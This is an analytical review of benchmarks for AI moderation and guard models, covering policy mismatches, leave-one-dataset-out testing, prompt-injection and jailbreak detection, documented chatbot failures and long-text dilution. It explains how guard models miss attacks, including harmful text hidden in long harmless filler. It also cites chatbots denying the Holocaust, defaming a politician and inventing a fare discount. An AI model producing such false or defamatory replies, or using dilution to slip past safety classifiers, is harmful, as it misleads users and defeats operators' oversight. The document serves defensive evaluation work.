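The choice of mode matters much less when the model judges chatbot responses. Across seven English response benchmarks, the two modes of the 8B model differ by 6.3 points on SafeRLHF and by less than two points on each of the others. Strict mode averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best rival, so Qwen3Guard leads on responses without switching modes. The developers suspect that prompt benchmarks conflict more because their authors disagree about how much risk to accept before there is any response to judge.

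A policy can also cover a subject that others leave out. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for politically sensitive topics, defined as deliberately false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The developers tested the model on their own Chinese dataset of 1,412 prompts, 862 of them harmful. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 88.6 in strict mode, while the rivals scored between 5.7 and 48.3. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored about 76. The rivals scored low mostly because their training had little to do with this category, so their results are weak evidence about how well they understand Chinese. On a Chinese translation of ToxicChat, WildGuard scored 65.6, only five points below its English score.

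### An audit of ToxicChat's labels

The ToxicChat labels have also been reviewed. *CourtGuard* describes a moderation system in which one language model argues that a chatbot's response is harmful, a second defends it, and a third judges. Before the debate, the system retrieves relevant passages from written policies, by default those of OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons. An operator can change the rules by replacing these documents.

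The researchers compared CourtGuard with other systems on 270 conversations from ToxicChat. None of the 21 configurations they tested reached an F1 of 0.6. The two best versions of CourtGuard scored 0.58, WildGuard 0.53, Llama Guard 4 0.49 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model 0.32. Judging by the published accuracy and recall, about a third of the conversations count as harmful, so flagging all of them would have scored 0.50. Fourteen of the 21 configurations scored no higher than that.

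The experiment tested the systems on a different task from the one ToxicChat was labelled for. Lin and colleagues labelled prompts, whereas the instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard were to judge only the chatbot's response and to use the prompt as context. If a user makes a toxic request and the chatbot refuses, the conversation is harmful according to the label but safe according to the instructions, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly would be marked wrong.

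To find out why CourtGuard disagreed with the labels, the researchers reviewed those cases by hand. They changed a label only when three human auditors unanimously agreed with CourtGuard. This happened for 14.44% of the sample, or 39 conversations. The researchers give three main reasons:

- **Empty replies.** Some conversations contain no reply from the chatbot. An empty reply can't help anyone do harm, but the prompt may still be toxic.
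- **Prompt intent against response harm.** ToxicChat labels attempted jailbreaks even when the chatbot refuses them. A policy about responses treats the refusal as safe.
- **Different rules on sexual content.** Many prompts involve erotica or harassment near the borderline. Policies draw the line in different places, especially for text that is explicit but gives no harmful instructions.

After the changes, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.78 for one of the two best versions of CourtGuard, from 0.53 to 0.66 for WildGuard, and from 0.32 to 0.50 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

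The new scores favour CourtGuard because the auditors examined only cases where it disagreed with the original label, so every change turned one of its errors into a correct answer. Its accuracy rose from 72% to 86%, and this 14-point gain almost exactly matches the share of labels that changed. The auditors did not check for cases where CourtGuard and the original label were both wrong.

WildGuard's results are better evidence that the changes made sense for judging responses. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, which implies that its classifications matched about 35 of the 39 new labels.

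In the main text, the researchers describe the changes in terms of "label noise", but in the appendix they call the problem in ToxicChat an "objective mismatch" and stress that a changed label doesn't mean the original benchmark was wrong. The appendix's description is better, because most of the reasons they list for changing labels would arise even if Lin and colleagues had applied their own definition perfectly. The audited labels suit a test of responses, and the original ones suit a test of prompts.

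### Supplying the policy when the model runs

One response to conflicting policies is to give the model the relevant policy along with each text, as Meta did with Llama Guard and OpenAI later did with gpt-oss-safeguard. In its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI explained that a traditional classifier infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy, so it must be retrained when the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes a policy, and the model reasons about how it applies before giving a verdict. The operator can read this reasoning and revise the policy if the results are wrong.

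The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI's set |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 81.0 | 79.8 |
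| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.9 | 78.7 |

OpenAI used its internal policies for its own set, with one adapted to allow for later changes, and wrote a short prompt based on some of those policies for ToxicChat. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored within four points of Qwen3Guard's better mode on ToxicChat and slightly above it on OpenAI's set. They beat Qwen3Guard's strict mode by more than ten points on both sets. Much of this ability was already present in the general-purpose gpt-oss models, which scored only 2.5 to 4.2 points lower than the versions with safety training.

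Qwen3Guard scored higher in loose mode on both of these benchmarks, so they don't show whether gpt-oss-safeguard would become stricter under a stricter policy. A result on Aegis would have tested this, but OpenAI didn't publish one. OpenAI's set also favours the model, because the company wrote both the model's instructions and the policy behind the labels.

The smaller model's two results on ToxicChat show how much the instructions can matter. Its F1 was 79.9% in OpenAI's test and 32% in *CourtGuard*'s. The samples differ, but *CourtGuard*'s had a larger share of harmful examples, which should have made a high F1 easier to reach. The more likely cause is that *CourtGuard* gave the model a policy about responses, although ToxicChat's labels are for prompts.

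There is some evidence that the approach also works for policies unlike ordinary safety policies. The same researchers gave three systems Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and 100 edits to classify, half of them vandalism. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each classified 90 correctly, and the plain gpt-oss-20b model 86. A difference of four edits is too small to show that safety training helped, but all three applied the unfamiliar rules fairly well.

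Applying several policies at once is harder. OpenAI ran an internal test that counts a text as correct only if the model gives the right answer under every policy supplied. The 120b model scored 46.3%, the 20b model 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. A model can score this low and still be fairly accurate on each policy. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right on about 47% of texts. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies the test used, so readers can't work out the accuracy for a single policy.

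OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every text takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's product launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute.

How an operator supplies the policy also varies by model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests models on the rules of the social network Bluesky. One guard model accepts new category definitions in place of its built-in ones. The researchers run another, Shieldstral-1.0-3B, ten times per post, supplying the full policy each time but asking about only one harm label. They treat the post as safe if no label scores above 0.5, and otherwise choose the highest-scoring label. Such choices can change a model's test score, as they may have done for ShieldGemma on ToxicChat.

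### Roblox's own rules

Nandwana and colleagues built a test around the unusually detailed policy of the game platform Roblox. Besides common categories such as hate and violence, the policy restricts profanity, political figures, requests for donations and attempts to direct users to other platforms, many of which would be acceptable in a general-purpose chatbot.

Their dataset, RobloxGuard-Eval, has 2,872 pairs of prompts and responses. Staff wrote the prompts to provoke violations, so the dataset is weak evidence of what ordinary Roblox users type. Three policy experts labelled each pair, and at least two had to agree on the label. In 892 pairs (31%), the response breaks a rule.

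| Model | F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5 |
| BingoGuard | 25.9 |
| NemoGuard | 23.6 |
| WildGuard | 15.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5 |

Four of the seven models score below 30%, although flagging every response would score 47%. WildGuard scored 15.1 here but 75.4 on the responses in its own test set, so it isn't generally unable to judge responses. It was built around a policy that lacks most of Roblox's special rules. Nandwana and colleagues write that they included Roblox's policy categories in their tests, but don't explain how they supplied them to each rival model. Llama Guard 3's score is therefore hard to interpret, because that model can take custom categories as input.

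An experiment by Nandwana and colleagues contradicts their claim that Roblox Guard's lead shows it adapts to new policies without special tuning. Nearly half of the model's 384,233 training examples are synthetic, which the researchers generated by giving a language model Roblox's policy. When they trained a version without these examples, F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval fell from 79.6 to 20.3, about the level of the rivals. On ToxicChat, it fell only from 79.1 to 74.8.

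The version without synthetic data was still trained on three public datasets, each with its own categories in the instructions. Training on several written policies was evidently not enough for this 8-billion-parameter model to apply Roblox's policy. GPT-4o scored 66.3 without any training by Roblox, so a strong general-purpose model may be a better choice for an operator with unusual rules and no labelled data.

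## Leave-one-dataset-out testing across 18 datasets

A classifier's score on one outside dataset can depend heavily on which dataset the testers pick. Testing on many datasets in turn gives a range of scores. Researchers studying abusive language on social media made such comparisons before guard models existed.

### Earlier work on abusive language

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained the same simple text classifier on each of six datasets, then tested every version on all six. They first reduced each dataset's labels to two classes, abusive and not abusive. The table gives macro F1 as a percentage. Each dataset except Jigsaw is named after its lead creator.

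| Test dataset | Source | Trained on the same dataset | Best result from another dataset | Worst result from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Wikipedia | 88.2 | 84.7 | 54.8 |
| Founta | Twitter | 87.3 | 85.8 | 55.7 |
| Razavi | Mixed | 83.3 | 76.2 | 49.3 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 80.5 | 64.8 | 59.2 |
| Warner | Mixed | 71.8 | 66.1 | 55.7 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 70.4 | 62.5 | 52.9 |

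Classifiers trained on a different dataset always did worse than the one trained on the test dataset, but the gap varied widely. On Founta's tweets, the classifier trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments scored 85.8, only 1.5 points below the one trained on those tweets. The classifier trained on Waseem's dataset scored 60.9, even though that dataset also comes from Twitter.

Wiegand and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling. The Jigsaw and Founta datasets combine random samples with additional abuse, whereas the Waseem dataset comes from searches for words likely to appear near abuse. Many of Waseem's tweets were about women as football commentators, and words like "football" and "sport" appeared almost only in the abusive tweets. The classifier trained on this dataset flagged 70% of a random sample of 500 tweets that mentioned football or sport, though at most 5% of the sample was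 abusive. The datasets also differ in their raters and definitions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sampling.

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) found another weakness in Waseem's dataset. Two users had written 65% of its hateful tweets, so a classifier could do well by recognising those two users. The paper also re-examined two published methods that had F1 scores of at least 93% on this dataset, and found errors in both. One learned its word representations from the training and test tweets together. The other made three copies of each hateful tweet before splitting the data, so nearly every hateful test tweet had a copy in the training set.

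Correcting these errors lowered macro F1 to 73 and 80 for the two methods. When the test tweets came from users who were not in the training data, it fell to 44 and 35. On another team's tweets, it was about 47 for both methods. Arango and colleagues then limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a third dataset. This halved the number of training examples, but F1 for hateful tweets on the other team's data rose from about 21 to 53 for one method and 62 for the other.

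*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed eight studies that compared datasets. The reported losses ranged from 2 points of macro F1 to more than 30. Their findings differed on what makes good training data. Some attributed better transfer to a large share of abusive posts, but in the experiments of Wiegand and colleagues, classifiers trained on the two datasets with the least abuse transferred best. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) found that combining datasets made classifiers more robust, even when the combined training set was no larger than a single dataset.

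### Leaving out each dataset in turn

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied a stricter version of this test to detecting malicious prompts sent to language models. Malicious prompts are a wider class than toxic ones and include requests for harmful content, jailbreak prompts, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that a chatbot reads for its user, such as an email, and they can be politely worded.

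The study covers 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. The procedure is to train a classifier on every dataset except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been the test set:

score for dataset *i* = metric(classifier trained on all datasets except *i*, tested on dataset *i*)

Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, so there were 17 rounds of testing instead of 18. The method comes from research on other kinds of distribution shift, where it is called leave-one-domain-out testing.

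As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. Fomin recorded the activations at the end of the user's message and trained a logistic regression classifier on them, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Each round takes only minutes, while fine-tuning a guard model 17 times would take much longer.

For comparison, Fomin ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the datasets together, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for classifiers built on four language models. A point is 0.01. The gaps are as Fomin reports them, and three differ slightly from the difference between the scores shown.

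| Language model | Cross-validation | Left-out datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the area was also 0.997 on held-out splits. An area of 0.996 means that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores below a randomly chosen benign one about 0.4% of the time. At 0.912, this happens 8.8% of the time, 22 times as often.

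Part of the gap may come from shifting thresholds. Eleven datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so they have no ROC area of their own, and Fomin calculated a single area from the pooled scores of all the rounds. Each round uses a different classifier. If one gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled area falls even if both rank prompts well. The scores did shift, since the best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another.

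Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on a held-out split with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. These results use Llama-3.1-8B and a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Malicious | Held-out split | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
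| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so its true gap could easily be zero. Safeguard's small gap might mean that the classifier learned something general, or that another dataset in the collection closely resembles Safeguard.

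The results also depend on the underlying language model. InjecAgent is a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools. When Fomin left it out of the training data, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its prompts and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, although both had cross-validation scores above 0.99.

### When the dataset gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones. A classifier that recognises one of these eleven datasets can therefore label every prompt in it correctly. Datasets are easy to recognise because they have their own formats. In Mosscap, for example, every prompt comes after the same instruction to guard a password.

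Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts activations into a longer list of more interpretable features, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

The published counts can be used to estimate how much this shortcut could raise a classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier recognises every dataset perfectly but can't tell malicious prompts from benign ones within a dataset, so it gives each prompt a score equal to the malicious share of its dataset. It would label every prompt correctly in the eleven single-class datasets, which hold 61% of all prompts, and pick the more common label in the other six. Its accuracy would be about 90% and its ROC area about 0.97, well above the real classifier's 0.912 on left-out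 datasets.

The Enron result fits this explanation. When Enron's ordinary business emails were left out, most of the emails still in the training data were malicious ones from two prompt-injection datasets. The classifier probably learned to associate the email format with attacks. It wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron's emails, compared with 0.8% on the held-out split. For the other benign datasets, it flagged between 0.4% and 7.6% of prompts when each was left out.

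Recognising which dataset a prompt comes from can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on held-out datasets. Half of Jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so knowing that a prompt comes from there gives no clue to its label, yet accuracy still fell by 25.4 points. The average gap across five datasets containing both classes was 12.5 points. The classifier must have learned patterns that separate the two classes within one dataset but not in others.

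Fomin also reports an average gap of 41.1 points when a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, is included. That average can't be for the main classifier, because it would require a gap of about 91 points on BIPIA. The main classifier was right on 63.1% of BIPIA when that dataset was left out of training, so its gap there can't exceed 37 points. The appendix averages may come from another layer of the model, but the four mixed datasets in the table above also show gaps, two of them large.

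Templates can create such regularities. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a classifier that scored 100% on a random split of its data and 75.5% when the researchers withheld three types of attack from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin checked whether each feature kept its weight when a dataset was removed from training. With *w* as the feature's usual weight and *w*(−*i*) as its weight without dataset *i*:

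retention = the lowest value of *w*(−*i*) / *w* over all datasets

A feature with a retention of 0.03 loses nearly all its weight when one particular dataset is left out, so it was useful mainly because of that dataset. Fomin classed features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, including 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features. But deleting all 14 changed the average ROC area on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

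Fomin then tried seven remedies. Giving small datasets more weight or balancing the types of attack slightly lowered average accuracy. Balancing malicious and benign examples had almost no effect. The largest gain was 0.7 points, from deleting shortcut features in the classifier built on Gemma.

Domain adversarial training added 0.4 points and gave unstable results on individual datasets. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI gained much more from it, but they had unlabelled text from the service they wanted to moderate. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the classifier gets no text from the held-out dataset. The method also tries to make the datasets indistinguishable, which is risky when one is entirely malicious and another entirely benign.

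Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. Removing the dataset-identifying directions also raised the share of attacks caught by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another. Information that identifies the dataset evidently overlaps with information that identifies an attack, so removing the first also removes some of the second.

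### What the procedure misses

A left-out dataset differs from the training data in its labelling policy as well as its text. Fomin gave all 18 datasets the same two labels, as Wiegand and colleagues had done with theirs, but this does not make the rules for assigning those labels the same. The classifier caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out, although both are collections of harmful requests. Some of HarmBench's prompts ask for copyrighted text. If the classifier let those through, it may have recognized what they asked for but never learned that such requests count as malicious.

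The comparison with Llama Guard 3 has the same problem. At a false positive rate of 3%, Llama Guard caught 97% of the harmful requests but only 29% of the jailbreak prompts and 15% of the attempts to extract a password. Fomin's classifier, with its threshold set to match that rate, caught 64%, 56% and 54% respectively. Meta built Llama Guard to find harmful content, and a request for a password in a game is not harmful under its policy. Relabelling a sample from each left-out dataset under one policy would show how much of a gap comes from differences in labelling rules.

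The procedure also assumes that the datasets are unrelated. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%, so training on each had raised accuracy on the other. Developers of guard models would face this problem too, because several of the public datasets they use share prompts or a website. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact duplicates in other datasets. Leaving out one dataset does not remove its duplicates from the rest, which makes the benign datasets look easier than they are.

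A more basic limit is that the left-out datasets are still research collections. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well public hate speech classifiers work on academic datasets and on real Twitter traffic. Annotators labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The classifiers had an average precision of 40% on the academic datasets but 9.4% on the random tweets. Much of this fall is probably due to low prevalence, since only about 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. But the classifiers also confused offensive tweets with hateful ones. Averaged over the languages and countries, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful.

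Fomin's collection contains no random sample of a chatbot's traffic. Fomin acknowledges that it also can't be used to measure how well a classifier would hold up against people who study the classifier and change their prompts to get past it.

Some developers have started to use the method. *Gate AI* (2026) tests a detector of jailbreak prompts and prompt injections on 16 benchmarks with a single threshold, and one of its checks is leave-one-dataset-out testing. Its headline results still come from cross-validation that splits the data at random by row.

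### Predicting errors when nobody may read the conversations

An operator would ideally label some of its own traffic and measure the classifier's errors directly. Some companies promise customers that no employee will read their conversations, which rules this out. *CorrectGuard*, from three researchers at Microsoft, tests a substitute. A second model reads each text together with the guard model's verdict and estimates:

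probability of a correct verdict = P(true label = verdict | text, verdict)

The researchers trained this second model on labelled public data from 12 of 13 datasets and tested it on the one left out. The best versions used GPT-5.4 with written instructions and ten labelled examples. Averaged over the datasets, the guard models' verdicts were right 58% of the time for Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, 68% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether those verdicts were right 84%, 79% and 83% of the time, respectively. The gains were uneven, and the best version for Qwen3Guard did better than always trusting the verdict in only six of the 13 datasets.

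These gains may arise simply because GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than these guard models. With only two labels, predicting that a verdict is wrong is the same as predicting the opposite label, so a model that judges verdicts with 84% accuracy is also a moderation classifier with 84% accuracy. The paper gives no result for GPT-5.4 classifying the texts directly, but an operator that can run GPT-5.4 on its traffic might do just as well using it as the moderator.

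Some privacy rules also bar software from reading the text. For this case, the researchers reduced each text to a noisy string of 3,072 bits meant to hide its content. A small model trained on these strings did little better than always trusting the guard model, with accuracy changing by −0.5 to +3.1 points.

The predictions were more useful for ranking verdicts. With the best ranking for each guard model, an operator could keep the most trusted 24% to 36% of verdicts, with at most 10% of them wrong, and send the rest to a stronger model. Across all verdicts, 33% to 44% were wrong. But the researchers needed the true labels to find the cut-off that gave a 10% error rate. An operator who can't read any conversations has to use a cut-off from other datasets, where the same score may correspond to a different error rate. The researchers recommend the method for ranking verdicts and advise against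 using it to estimate a guard model's overall accuracy.

### A fall on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones written for the study. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard 8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

A gap in overall accuracy between the public and new prompts could combine three effects, and it doesn't show how much each contributed. Qwen3Guard may have trained on some of the public prompts, but Alibaba has not named its training data. The new prompts may also be harder, since their author may have favoured kinds of prompt that were likely to succeed. Finally, about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so accuracy on the new set almost entirely measures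 recall.

Young reports results for harmful and harmless prompts separately, which allows a rough estimate of how much the mix of the two contributes to each model's drop in accuracy. The contribution differs greatly between models. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Nearly all of its drop comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the second set, since the model almost always passes those. The mix explains very little of Qwen3Guard's drop, because its recall on harmful prompts fell from about 90% to about a third.

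The results offer no similar way to separate contamination from difficulty. Testing for contamination would require new prompts that no model could have trained on, written by the same method as the public prompts and equally hard. If Qwen3Guard did as well on the new prompts as on the public ones, contamination would be an unlikely explanation for the fall.

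## RealHarm: moderation systems tested on documented chatbot failures

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how many real chatbot failures existing moderation systems would have stopped. It uses conversations that had already gone wrong in public, whereas researchers sampled, wrote or generated most of the test texts described so far.

### Collecting failures and writing safe versions

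The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about AI failures), social media and news sites. They kept only incidents that involved a text chatbot, could have harmed the organisation running it, and came with credible evidence and most of the exact conversation. This left 68 conversations. In one of them, a user asks Microsoft's chatbot Tay whether the Holocaust happened, and Tay replies that it was made up. In another, Meta's BlenderBot calls a Dutch politician a terrorist.

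RealHarm pairs each harmful conversation with a safe version, so half of its 136 conversations are harmful. GPT-4o drafted the safe versions by rewriting the chatbot's replies to remove the misbehaviour, and the researchers edited the drafts. The user's messages stayed the same.

None of the ten moderation systems could process a whole conversation. Some accepted only single messages, and others only the latest exchange. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore scored them message by message. A system counted as catching a failure if it flagged any message in the conversation, from either the user or the chatbot. In the safe versions, the researchers checked only the chatbot's messages, because the user's messages could still be objectionable.

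The rule makes the systems look better than they are, though the worry behind it is reasonable. A system that flagged every user message and no chatbot message would catch all 68 failures with no false alarms, even though in practice it would also block all 68 safe conversations. The rule may favour Azure in particular. The researchers ran it with Prompt Shield, which looks for attacks in user messages and so could not raise a false alarm in the safe half of the test. Separate results for user and chatbot messages would have avoided the problem.

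### Results by system

The false alarm rates below are the share of the 68 safe conversations that each system flagged. The paper's "FPR" column instead divides false alarms by all flags, which gives one minus the precision. The last three rows show general-purpose language models that the researchers tested for comparison.

| System | Failures caught | Detection rate | False alarms | False alarm rate |
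|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 76% | 35 | 51% |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 | 69% | 8 | 12% |
| Lakera | 38 | 56% | 33 | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50% | 17 | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 49% | 1 | 1% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 43% | 12 | 18% |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 43% | 19 | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35% | 12 | 18% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 8 | 12% | 0 | 0% |
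| Perspective | 7 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 90% | 5 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 88% | 3 | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 75% | 2 | 3% |

LLM Guard had the highest detection rate of the ten systems, but it flagged half of the safe conversations. Its F1 score was 67%, the same as a system would get by flagging every conversation. Lakera barely distinguished the failures from their corrected versions.

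With 68 conversations in each half, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The zeros in the false alarm column are even less informative, because a tool that wrongly flags 4% of safe conversations would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 68 tested. On a service with a million harmless daily conversations, that tool would raise 40,000 false alarms a day. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark.

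### Failures that a toxicity classifier is not built to catch

Le Jeune and colleagues report how common each kind of failure is, but they do not break down detection by kind. The right-hand column compares these kinds with the usual content policies of moderation classifiers.

| Kind of failure | Share | Covered by ordinary content policies? |
|---|---|---|
| False or invented information | 33% | No |
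| Replies that don't fit the conversation | 12% | No |
| Users derailing the chatbot, for example by prompt injection | 10% | Only by attack detectors |
| Conduct that damages the brand | 9% | No |
| Unsettling replies | 9% | Partly, if aggressive |
| Bias and discrimination | 8% | Yes |
| Encouraging crime | 7% | Usually |
| Violence and toxicity | 7% | Yes |
| Bad guidance to vulnerable people | 5% | Partly, for self-harm |

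At least 54% of the labels are for failures that a content policy would not normally cover. Bias, crime, violence and toxicity make up 22%. (A conversation can have several labels, and since the shares add up to 100%, they are probably shares of labels.)

Perspective and OpenAI's tool caught 10% and 12% of the failures, but even a perfect detector of bias, violence and toxicity would catch only around 15%, or somewhat more if those labels are spread over many conversations. The two tools may have done fairly well on the harms they were designed for, or they may have missed many of those and flagged other conversations because of something the user wrote. We can't tell which without detection rates for each kind of harm. *GuardSet-X* (2025), which tested guard models on synthetic examples, found that performance varied a great deal by category.

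False information is hard to catch because its wording can look normal. RealHarm reviews an incident in which Air Canada's chatbot made false claims about a discount. A classifier would have needed the airline's fare rules to recognise the error. Lowering the threshold on a toxicity classifier would not help with such failures, so an operator worried about them needs a system that checks replies against the operator's own documents.

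GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught more failures than any of the ten moderation systems. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught about as many as LLM Guard, with 2 false alarms instead of 35. But all three had several advantages. The researchers gave them the whole conversation and a list of nine kinds of failure derived from the same incidents. Their training data may also have included news reports about some of the incidents. GPT-4o had drafted the safe replies too, so it might have recognised its own style, though Claude did about as well without that advantage. The results are decent evidence that a capable model can apply a policy of this kind, but they don't show how much of the lead over the ten moderation systems comes from the model and how much from the instructions.

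### Which failures reach the public

People report a chatbot's failure when it is shocking, funny or embarrassing to a large company. A bank's chatbot that gives a customer the wrong interest rate is unlikely to make the news. Le Jeune and colleagues also selected for harm to the operator, and 87% of the incidents mainly damaged the operator's reputation. Their percentages therefore describe publicised failures, which could differ a lot from the ones users meet most often.

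The selection also affects the detection rates, because some of the chatbots already had guardrails or safety filters, and their public failures are ones those filters missed. A moderation system that resembles the existing filter would tend to miss the same failures, as in the test that Zheng and colleagues built from the misses of OpenAI's tool. The systems' recall could be much higher on all the harmful replies these chatbots drafted, including those the filters blocked.

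A larger collection would reduce the random error but not the selection bias that comes from relying on public reports. For example, in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 AI incidents involving children by type of harm and type of failure, but these incidents also came from public reports.

The RealHarm researchers work for Giskard, a French company that sells AI security products. In May 2026 it launched a guardrail product, according to Tech.eu's *Meet the French startup fixing the guardrail gap holding enterprise AI back* (2026). Giskard therefore stands to benefit from a finding that existing guardrails leave a large gap. However, it has published the dataset, so others can rerun the test, and other companies' general-purpose models got the best results in the paper.

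### Long texts

Several RealHarm conversations have more than one exchange, and the researchers attribute some of the misses to systems that assess each message in isolation. A system that reads everything at once can still fail when the text is long. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short labelled texts from 17 moderation benchmarks inside longer harmless ones and measured whether guard models still classified the text correctly.

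The filler came from Wikipedia, and the finished texts ran from 256 to 32,768 words. The researchers placed the short text at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. They tested 13 models, two of them in both strict and loose mode. Average recall on harmful texts across the 15 resulting sets of scores fell from 73% at the shortest length to 23% at the longest. The table shows recall for six of the models.

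| Model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 7% | 0% |

WildGuard and PolyGuard score similarly on short texts but differ by more than 70 points at 4,096 words, a gap an operator would miss by relying on a benchmark of single prompts. Some of WildGuard's loss at the longest length is due to formatting, since about 40% of its outputs were unreadable and the researchers counted those as wrong.

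To separate the effect of length from the effect of dilution, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. Recall fell by only 18 points between the shortest and longest texts, compared with 51 points when the rest of the text was harmless. As the harmless filler grew, the six models whose internals they examined gave a smaller share of attention to the harmful passage and showed a weaker preference for the label "unsafe" over "safe".

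The average recall of six models also fell, from 69% to 27%, when the researchers surrounded the harmful request with real chats from WildChat instead of an encyclopedia article. This makes the finding more relevant to chatbots, because an encyclopedia article is not much like a long conversation. But the harmful passage was still an insertion, and in a real conversation the harm may build up over many turns, with no single passage that a moderator would remove.

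That difference matters for the remedy that worked best. It cuts the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if the model flags any piece. With the size of the pieces tuned for each model and text length, this raised scores by an average of 22 points over five long-text tests. But it can't catch harm that only shows when two distant turns are read together, and it gives the model many more chances to raise a false alarm. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors were independent, it would flag 47% of harmless texts made of 64 pieces:

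1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

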